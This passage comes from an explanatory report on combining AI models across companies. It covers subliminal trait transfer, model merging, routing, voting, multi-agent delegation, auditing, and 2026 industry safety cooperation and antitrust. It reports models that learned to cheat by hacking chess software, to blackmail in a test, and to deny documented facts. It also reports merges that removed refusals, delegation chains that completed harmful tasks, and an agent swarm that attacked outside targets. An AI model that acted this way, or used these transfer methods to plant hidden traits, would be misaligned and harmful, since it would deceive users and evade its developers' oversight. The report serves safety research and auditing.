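Later experiments make that explanation unlikely for numbers, and they test more than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking the software. Students trained on 100,000 of the teacher's number lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for control students trained on numbers from models that hadn't learned to cheat.

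Skills can pass too. The same team trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to spelling. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. A different training set-up raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%. In a harder test, the teacher had learned an arbitrary mathematical function. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each word learned part of the function, but one trained on the words alone learned only the format of the answers. The chess students also had the probabilities, so some of these results apply more to a company with privileged access to its partner's model than to an ordinary customer.

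### Why imitation on one input changes the answer to another

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and a teacher start from the same parameters, a small training step toward the teacher's outputs, on any input, moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction or leaves them unchanged.

The small model used earlier, a × x + b, shows why. The teacher and the student both start with a = 2 and b = 0. Training then moves the teacher to a = 2.4 and b = 0.2. The trait in this example is the teacher's answer for x = 10, which has risen from 20 to 24.2. The student is trained only on the teacher's answer for x = 1, which is 2.6.

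The student's own answer for x = 1 is 2, so the gap is 0.6 and the gradient is −1.2 for each parameter. A step of one hundredth of the gradient raises both a and b by 0.012. To compare directions, multiply the student's change in each parameter by the teacher's change and add the results:

0.012 × 0.4 + 0.012 × 0.2 = 0.0072

The sum is positive, so the student has moved the teacher's way. For any other input, with a step size s, the student's changes are 2s × gap × x and 2s × gap, and the sum is

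2s × gap × (0.4x + 0.2) = 2s × gap²

because the gap between the two models' answers is itself 0.4x + 0.2. A square can't be negative. At x = −0.5 the models agree and the student learns nothing, but every other input moves it toward the teacher.

If the student trains on x = 1 until it matches the teacher there, it ends with a = 2.3 and b = 0.3. Its answer for x = 10 is then 23.3, so it has picked up most of the trait.

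A student from another company might have the form a × (5 − x) + b, with starting values a = −2 and b = 10. This also simplifies to 2x, so before training it gives the same answers as the first student. But when it learns to answer 2.6 for x = 1, its answer for x = 10 falls.

| Model | Answer for x = 1 | Answer for x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both students before training | 2 | 20 |
| Teacher | 2.6 | 24.2 |
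| Student with the teacher's starting model | 2.6 | 23.3 |
| Student with the other design | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Two models that behave identically can still learn different things from the same example because their internal structures differ. For small changes around its starting point, a large network behaves almost linearly, so the argument applies to it too. The theorem doesn't predict how strongly a student will show a particular trait, especially after long training.

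Researchers understand fairly well what the student copies when it picks up a simple preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in a consistent direction, and that training on the teacher's lists shifts the student's activations similarly. When they cancelled the student's shift, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. Other models represent the same concept by a different direction, so training on the same lists has little effect on them. For skills, this is probably only part of the explanation, since Dubiński and colleagues could not fully reproduce their students' abilities by adding a single direction.

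### How the recipient's training method changes the result

Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by keeping the original parameters fixed and training small added tables, called adapters. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the parameters.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues traced the pattern to a flaw in the comparison. Nief and colleagues had used the same step size for every adapter, although small adapters need larger steps. When the step size was tuned for each adapter, the smallest ones transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student that trained all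 its parameters did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the student that trained all its parameters also acquired a strong preference. Repeating a small set of lists many times worked poorly compared with using new ones.

Restricted training may favour simple changes to a model, such as a preference for cats. Whatever the reason, a dataset that is harmless in the sender's tests can still change the recipient's model, just because the two companies train differently.

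### Which pairs of models passed traits on

Cloud and colleagues found that traits did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues had a similar result with letter counting. After they trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano on a Qwen teacher's answers, its accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. It reached 80.9% when they trained it directly on letter counting.

The most systematic comparison is by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small open models published in several versions that differed in random starting parameters, training text or the order of that text. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

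| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

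Traits can therefore pass between models that do not share a base model, but transfer is far stronger when they do. Between unrelated models, the trait usually increases only slightly in the student, though a few students gained much more. The strongest cross-model results for Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, damage that a commercial developer would notice.

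A shared base model matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, using the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model.

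Much of this signal, however, is visible in the teacher's word probabilities. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability even in text about something else. In a version of the test that used only the teacher's most likely words, transfer fell sharply when the team removed animal names from the comparison. Almost no transfer remained from the smaller of two Pythia models to the larger.

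### Ordinary text carries traits between unrelated models

Traits pass between companies' models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained models on other developers' answers to 20,000 general prompts. The first teacher was a Qwen model that often denies documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen. A classifier found only four answers related to sensitive Chinese topics. After training on the remaining answers, a Llama student denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training and 44% for the teacher.

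Another teacher, Google's Gemma 4, almost always blackmails in a well-known artificial test. Training a larger Nemotron model on Gemma 4's answers raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%, but a Qwen student trained on Gemma 4's answers did not learn to blackmail at all.

These results may not be subliminal learning in the strict sense. In related experiments by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher model with a preference for the United Kingdom answered everyday requests, and models from other families picked up the preference even after the answers were filtered. Feng, Springer and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which people and AI judges could often identify. A trace could be as small as a mention of rain or fish and chips. Better filters might catch such traces, but nobody has found any readable sign of a trait in the number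 lists.

Even so, removing suspicious examples has worked badly. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The student inherited a tendency to doubt that the year was 2026. Deleting the prompts where either of two teachers had mentioned a date made almost no difference, but keeping those prompts and substituting the other teacher's answers removed the habit. Conmy found the same with blackmail. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left the blackmail rate at 26%, while replacing the answers with those of a better-behaved model cut it to 8.7%. This is probably because deletion leaves the student without guidance on those subjects, so it generalizes from the teacher's remaining answers.

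### Distributed Subliminal Learning

*Distributed Subliminal Learning* turns the effect into a method of joint training. Several participants start from the same model:

1. Each participant trains its copy on its own private data.
2. It gives the trained copy random inputs, such as lists of numbers to continue, and records the outputs.
3. It sends the outputs to a coordinator and keeps its data and parameters.
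4. The coordinator trains a fresh copy of the common model on everyone's outputs.

In the two-parameter example, the teacher's answers for x = 1 and x = 2 would be enough to recover its a and b exactly. The paper proves a similar result for larger models. Close to the common starting point, training on the outputs recovers the weighted average of the participants' parameter changes, except for changes that the chosen inputs don't reveal. The method therefore approximates federated averaging without sending any parameters.

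The first test gave three participants a favourite animal, food and tree. The shared model kept 94.6% of the preferences, measured as a rise over the original model, compared with 87.8% for a model made by averaging the participants' adapters. In the second, ten participants trained on school maths problems and sent only continuations of random numbers:

| Model | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|
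| Original model | 10.2% |
| Average of the ten adapters | 10.8% |
| Distributed Subliminal Learning | 32.2% |
| Participants' own models, on average | 58.9% |

Lists of random numbers can teach a model some arithmetic, which is remarkable. But a participant would have no reason to adopt the shared model, since its own was far better. All ten participants had also trained on samples from the same collection, so the test doesn't show that the method can combine different knowledge.

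The rival method was also weak. An adapter consists of two tables that the model multiplies together, and the team averaged each table separately. If one participant's tables were the single numbers 1 and 1 and another's were −1 and −1, each pair would change the model by 1, but the averaged tables would be 0 and 0 and change nothing. A different way of merging adapters might have performed much better.

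The method's clearest advantage is the amount of data sent. Each participant in the maths test uploaded 49 times less than with adapters. In image recognition, with 20 participants, the savings came with a loss of accuracy that depended on the task:

| Images | Federated averaging | Distributed Subliminal Learning | Reduction in data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.3% | 96.8% | 8.9 times |
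| Everyday objects in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 66.3% | 56.3% | 136 times |
| Everyday objects in many categories (Tiny ImageNet) | 68.1% | 63.8% | 7.5 times |

The random inputs have to bring out the differences between the participants' models. Blurred random images, for example, worked better than pure noise for one kind of image network.

Competing laboratories could use the method only if they all started from the same model, which FlexOlmo would also require. The method also does not guarantee privacy. If random outputs can teach the coordinator's model what a participant learned, the coordinator can test that model to find out what the participant has been working on. Outsiders could do the same to any company that builds on a public model and lets them collect its outputs, even if those outputs look meaningless.

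### What a recipient can check, and what each check discloses

The risk is low for Nokia and Qualcomm, whose halves had different designs and a single task that the engineers could measure. It is harder to judge for Apple, because the public doesn't know whether its small models start from Gemini's parameters or its own. If they start from Gemini's, even filtered answers from Gemini could pass traits on. Developers who build on the same open model, such as Qwen or Llama, also share a base, perhaps without knowing it.

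The easiest check is to ask which base model produced the data. The sender only has to name the model, although a company that has quietly built its product on a rival's open model may not want to. If the base differs from the recipient's, hidden transfer through numbers or code is unlikely, but transfer through ordinary text or probabilities is still possible. A dataset can also instil a trait without a teacher model. In a preliminary experiment in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal just by choosing which uniformly random numbers it trained on. The numbers that worked best varied between models, so anyone trying this would want a copy of the recipient's base.

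The recipient can also train and test a trial student without disclosing anything to the sender, preferably alongside a control trained on another model's answers to the same prompts. The trial has to use the recipient's real training method and amount of data, for the reasons Feng, Springer and colleagues found. The test conditions also have to resemble real use. The student that named the wolf 50.4% of the time did so with the system prompt (standing instructions) used in its training, and the rate fell to 12.9% without a system prompt.

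Knowing what to test for is the harder problem. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a trait similar but not identical to the teacher's. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents searched for harmful training and had more trouble with subliminal learning than with any other method they faced.

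Looking inside the student can help with this, because the recipient doesn't have to guess the trait first. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its parameters alone. A recipient can do this privately, but an outside auditor would need the recipient's parameters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that works out prompts that reveal a dataset's likely effect before anyone trains on it.

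Other checks require more from the sender. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines a test that compares the student's first training step with the change in the teacher's parameters. The sender would have to share those parameters, although it exchanged a dataset to avoid doing so. The test also misses traits that pass through vocabulary the models share. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists inoculation prompting among the preventive methods. In this method, the student's training examples include the instruction that gave the teacher its trait, so the sender must know about the trait and disclose the instruction.

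Altering the data avoids these disclosures but doesn't reliably prevent transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroyed the signal. However, Tang and colleagues replaced every number in their Pythia teachers' lists with a random one, preserving only how often each number occurred. The students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect.

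## Combining finished models from different developers: failures and inspection

A company that trains on a partner's data can test the resulting model. Many joint systems instead combine finished models, each tested only by its own developer. Developers can merge the parameters of several models into one, choose among the models' answers by routing or voting, or let the models pass work to one another as agents. Any of these methods can produce a system that fails even though every model in it passed its own tests.

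### Merging parameters

Merging makes one model out of several by calculation alone, usually without further training. A common method starts from the base model and adds what each descendant has learned:

merged = base + λ₁ × (model 1 − base) + λ₂ × (model 2 − base)

The developer who merges the models chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Suppose a parameter is 2.0 in the base model, 2.4 in a version trained on mathematics and 1.9 in a version trained on medicine. With both weights at 0.5, the merged value is 2.0 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 2.15.

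The models need a common base for the same reason as in federated averaging. For example, two small networks both subtract q from p. In the first, unit 1 copies p, unit 2 copies q, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In the second, the units have swapped roles, so the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Averaging their weights gives a network in which each unit holds half of p plus half of q. Each output weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the merged network returns 0 for every input.

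Models trained from the same base usually keep their units in the same roles, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain. They also give a limit on how much worse the average of two models can be:

error of the average − average of the two errors ≤ (L / 8) × (distance between the models)²

L describes how quickly the slope of the error can change. Tripling the distance between the models makes the limit nine times as large. Further training usually moves a model only a short way from its base, which keeps the limit small. However, the formula covers only the error that the developer measures. A merge can preserve a model's mathematics score and still change how it responds to dangerous requests.

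Whoever merges the models needs all their parameters, so merging suits companies that build on the same open model or that trust one member of the group to hold everyone's parameters.

### Whether safety training survives a merge

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) warned that one bad model "spoils the bunch". Later work supports the warning for some contributors and some base models.

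Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, made 120 merged models from three open base models. To each base they added either a model trained on mathematics or one that no longer refused harmful requests. They then counted how many of 400 harmful requests the result complied with:

| Base model | Before merging | With the maths model | With the model that no longer refused |
|---|---|---|---|
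| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |

The apparent improvement with the maths model is mostly a scoring error involving copyright requests. The four merging methods gave nearly the same results, so the choice of contributor mattered much more than the method. One bad contributor was enough to spoil a well-trained base model, and the weakly trained Mistral got worse even with a harmless contributor.

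The tests above used fixed requests. When Ma and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the model, the maths merges based on Qwen complied with 28–38% of requests, compared with 10–24% on the same set without the attacks. Those based on Llama stayed at 12% or below, although the two groups had looked about equally safe before. Most of the weakness came from Qwen itself, since the attacks doubled its compliance rate from 24% to 48% even without a merge. A company that found the problem only after merging might wrongly blame the contributor.

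Even two models trained for safety can combine badly. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Gemma model to refuse harmful requests and another to grade how harmful a medical request is. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of attacks, compared with 88% for the first copy. But their grading accuracy was at most 12.9%, compared with 77% for the second copy and 25% for random guessing among four grades.

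Training for refusal had changed the parameters four to five times as much as training for grading, so it dominated the average. When the team trained both copies on equal amounts of data, one merging method recovered some of the grading ability, to 20%, but the merged model then refused only 29% of attacks. The team tested one pair of models with a billion parameters each, so the numbers may differ for larger models. At any size, though, a contributor's influence on a merge depends on how much it changed the parameters, which has little to do with how valuable its training was.

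Adding a model without safety training to a merge can also weaken the effect of other contributors' safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging each of two tuned models with its base model lowered its score for avoiding toxic text to about the base model's level, but hardly changed its hazardous knowledge.

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found merging more robust than these results suggest. They added one malicious model to five specialists, all built on Qwen2.5 7B. With one merging method, the average score did not fall, because the method tests each candidate and keeps it only if the merged score improves. The average score over ten tasks fell by at most 8% with a second method, which has no such test.

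With one of the malicious models, however, the second method's score on a test of reasoning about networks fell from 51.8% to 14.5%, while its other nine scores barely changed. A company that checked only the average, or left out that test, would have missed this serious failure.

### Routing questions to one model

A router lets each company keep its parameters secret, but each answer depends on the one model the router chooses, and nothing checks that answer. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a single malicious model cut the average performance of one router by up to 22% and of another by up to 35%. When the models discussed their answers instead, the loss was at most 7%.

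Two malicious models in a pool of eight severely reduced a router's accuracy. Feng and colleagues found that the router had sent those two 82% to 93% of the questions, while an even split would have sent them 25%. Two methods that combined several models' answers lost almost no accuracy.

This router chose models based on descriptions the participants supplied. A commercial router that relied on companies' own descriptions would have the same weakness and would give every company a reason to exaggerate.

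### Voting, and mistakes that models share

Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies.

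Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both erred, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The study doesn't establish why models share mistakes in general. Overlapping training text is a likely reason, and distillation between companies would probably make shared mistakes more common.

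Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, provide a way to calculate the effect. In their simplest version, each model has a score for each question:

score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

Both parts are drawn at random from a standard bell curve. A model that errs 10% of the time is wrong when its score falls in the lowest 10% of the distribution. If ρ is 0, the models err independently, and if it is 1, equally accurate models always err together. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject items such as computer programs and maths solutions. For open models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6.

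For three models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives these results per 1,000 questions:

| Number of models that are wrong | If they err independently | If ρ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 795 |
| One | 243 | 132 |
| Two | 27 | 51 |
| All three | 1 | 22 |

All three models fail together 22 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A majority vote is therefore wrong on 73 questions instead of 28, only a little better than a single model, which is wrong on 100. Even with an unlimited number of such models, the vote would get about 49 wrong.

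*Odds Law* (2026) expresses this as an effective number of voters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Here γ is the correlation between the votes themselves, about 0.32 in the example. The three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above about 3.1.

Suppose the three models check whether a piece of software is safe to install. If all three must approve it, they let through 2.2% of the dangerous programs, compared with 10% for one model. But if each also rejects 10% of the safe programs, with the same correlation between their errors, together they reject about 20%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Li and Hai found that choosing the number of required votes based on that harm reduced losses much more than modelling the correlation did, though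 modelling it also helped.

A vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

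There is less evidence about the leading commercial models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models confidently made some of the same mistakes, but the comparison covered only 46 questions.

### Agents that pass work to one another

When agents work in a chain, each may see only its own part of a task. Suppose one company's agent can read confidential files but can't send anything outside, and another's can send messages but can't read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves this principle. The smallest case has three abilities, two of which together unlock a forbidden third. Checking each ability separately, however carefully, can't reveal the problem.

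In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of division leads to harm. They gave 49 harmful tasks to six leading models, first to each model alone and then to two copies of it, one of which could delegate to the other.

| Model | Tasks fully carried out alone | Tasks fully carried out with delegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
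| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

Rewriting a request to remove the harmful part often didn't stop other models from completing the task. GPT-5 and Gemini passed on a plainly harmful instruction in only 2% of tasks, but the models they instructed completed far more than 2% of them.

The delegating models were also under pressure to finish the task, which may explain part of the increase. The results for Claude and Kimi show that delegation doesn't have to make a system less safe. If the first model refuses reliably, the second never receives the task. But in a system with several owners, the company that supplies the second model can't ensure that the first will refuse. In one mixed pair, GPT-5 carried out 61.2% of the tasks when a more permissive model gave it instructions.

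Safeguards can also interact badly. A measure meant to make the delegating model accountable cut DeepSeek's harmful delegation from 65.3% to 6.1%, but raised the share of tasks the GPT-5 pair completed from 36.7% to 53.1%.

Harm can build up over time as well as across models. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests agents with sequences of steps that each look legitimate but are unsafe together. The connection between models can also affect safety. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that replacing text with learned numerical links changed how a system responded to harmful requests, even though the models themselves stayed the same. Training the links for safety reduced the problem without changing the models. Two companies could therefore repair a shared system without opening their own models, but they would have to agree on who owns and tests the link.

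No general test can rule out these risks completely. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider a program meant to predict whether any possible agent will do something dangerous. They construct an agent that runs this program on itself and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the program must be wrong about that agent. They also prove that agents can be safe alone but unsafe together.

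These proofs assume unlimited computing. With limits on time and memory, a check is possible in principle but would generally take too long to be practical. The proofs also concern methods that must work for every agent, so a company can still verify a simple agent with few permissions if it is willing to reject agents it can't analyse.

### Secrecy makes faults harder to find

In the earlier example of secure aggregation, which hides each firm's update in a sum, three firms had gradients of 4, −1 and 3. If the third firm sends 300 instead of 3, the total is 303. The others can see that something is wrong, but the first firm can't tell which of its two partners caused it, because the cryptography hides a dishonest firm's update just as it hides an honest one's. If the third firm sends −3, the total is 0, which looks ordinary.

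A company that keeps its whole model secret creates a similar problem. Its partners can't look for hidden traits in the parameters, check which base model it used, or confirm that the model in service is the one they tested. They have several possible remedies:

| Remedy | What it can detect or limit | Main cost | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust averaging | Extreme updates | May discard unusual but correct data | Simple when updates are visible, hard to combine with secure aggregation |
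| Tests on outputs | Bad behaviour that the tests provoke | Repeated testing after every change | Practical, but fixed tests miss weaknesses |
| Outside auditor with access | Faults in data, parameters and software | Fees, and trust in someone who sees the secrets | Established for software, less reliable for what a model has learned |
| Signed records of origin | Altered files and undisclosed substitutions | Reveals suppliers and base models | Signatures are mature, but a signer can lie |
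| Proofs about a computation | A result that didn't come from the agreed calculation | Heavy computing to produce the proof | Early for large models |

Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with one that extreme values can't move far, such as the median. If three firms' honest gradients are 4, −1 and 3, their average is 2 and their median is 3. If the third firm sends 300 instead, the average rises to 101, but the median rises only to 4. Robust averaging gives less protection against a subtle attack. If the third firm sends −3, the median falls from 3 to −1.

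The median also treats an honest firm with unusual data much like an attacker. This is a serious drawback in a joint project, since unusual data may be the main reason to invite that firm. A server also has to compare individual updates to find the median, which secure aggregation prevents. Cryptographic methods can compare hidden numbers, but they require far more computing and communication than a sum does. A less demanding compromise is to limit the size of each update and have each firm prove that its hidden update is within the limit, though an attacker could still do damage without exceeding it.

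Developers can test a partner's model on its outputs without access to the partner's secrets. Yang and colleagues had a separate model score the first answers of every model in a pool, then excluded the lowest-scoring models. This restored about 95% of the original performance and worked better than having the models in the pool score one another. But the malicious models they tested misbehaved openly, and one that misbehaved only in rare circumstances would probably pass.

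Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. A judge from a different company is therefore a less independent check than it seems.

An auditor with access to the parameters can check for problems that tests on outputs miss. Ma and colleagues could often identify a contribution that removed refusals before merging it, by comparing its parameter changes with changes known to have that effect. Their method detects only removals similar to the one used for comparison, and it can't find a weakness that was already in the base model. They recommend using it to decide which merges to attack-test first.

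The companies also have to agree on what the auditor may see. MELLODDY's outside audit covered the software, so it would not have revealed bad data from one of the drug companies. An auditor examining a combined system would need access to every part and would have to examine it again whenever any company changed its model.

To create a signed record, the developer calculates a short fingerprint of a model or dataset and signs it with a secret key. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A record that also names the base model and any teacher models would help a partner judge the risk of subliminal learning.

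Allen and colleagues note that a system can certify which source web data came from, but not that the source was right. Similarly, a signature on a statement about a model's training shows who made the statement, but not whether it is true. The signature does make it harder for the signer to deny the statement later, which may matter once the companies disagree about who was responsible.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend can't tell them apart. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them to you again. If you correctly say whether your friend swapped them 20 times in a row, the chance of doing so by guessing is about one in a million. Your friend now knows that the balls differ, but not which one is red.

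A developer could use the same principle to prove that a secret model with a certain fingerprint produced a certain answer. Allen and colleagues say that checking such a proof usually takes much less work than repeating the calculation. They also warn that people often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely short, so a company that needs secrecy should check that the method provides it. They consider the combination of AI with these tools to be at a very early stage.

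Trusted hardware, the isolated part of a chip described earlier, can certify a calculation with less computation if the companies trust the chip maker. Two companies could load their secret models into it, run an agreed set of tests on the combined system and release only the scores. This would resolve much of the conflict between secrecy and inspection, but the certificate would be only as informative as the tests. Ma and colleagues' Qwen merges could have received a valid certificate for refusing most of the fixed requests, yet a different attack would still have succeeded against them 66% to 76% of the time.

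## Rival laboratories, safety cooperation and US antitrust law

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems without exchanging parameters or training data. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how each company ran its own internal tests on models the other had already released. Each also relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. The companies published their findings in August.

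OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It reported that they were very good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but that users could get around their safeguards more easily than those of its own o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models declined less often and made up more answers.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests. All the models from both companies except o3 were too ready to flatter users or agree with them.

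Felstead points out that the tests covered only public models, so any faults they found had already reached customers. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would reveal upcoming models to a competitor.

The companies also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced that members had agreed to share safety information voluntarily. Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works.

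### The events of September 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, during a test.

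Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step would be legally difficult and need government support, such as a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

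OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed with the essay, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws.

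On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He did not expect to need a waiver. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Lehane compared the work to the airline industry, where competitors may share sensitive safety information. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the same day that he was "deeply suspicious" of the requests for exemptions. Attorney General Todd Blanche said he wouldn't prejudge the question.

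Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on September 18. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the consumers argue that this reduces the value of their paid subscriptions. They want damages, a court order to stop the alleged conduct and a jury trial. The case is in its first months, and the allegations are untested.

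Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight. On September 29, technology leaders signed an accord at the White House that promised internal monitoring, outside audits and supervision by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

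By November, outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) now proposed legislation, including limits on the speed of AI development. If a law set those limits, the companies would not have to agree on them privately.

### The planned standards body

The companies have provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the idea to July 14, when Hassabis proposed an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers.

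Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted to set up their AI safety organization with the government. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

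SAFA would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn the laboratories' existing promises into specific practices. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department already does. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The comparison with FINRA omits that US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. SAFA would have no such legal powers or supervision, so a court would probably treat its rules as agreements among competitors.

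### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

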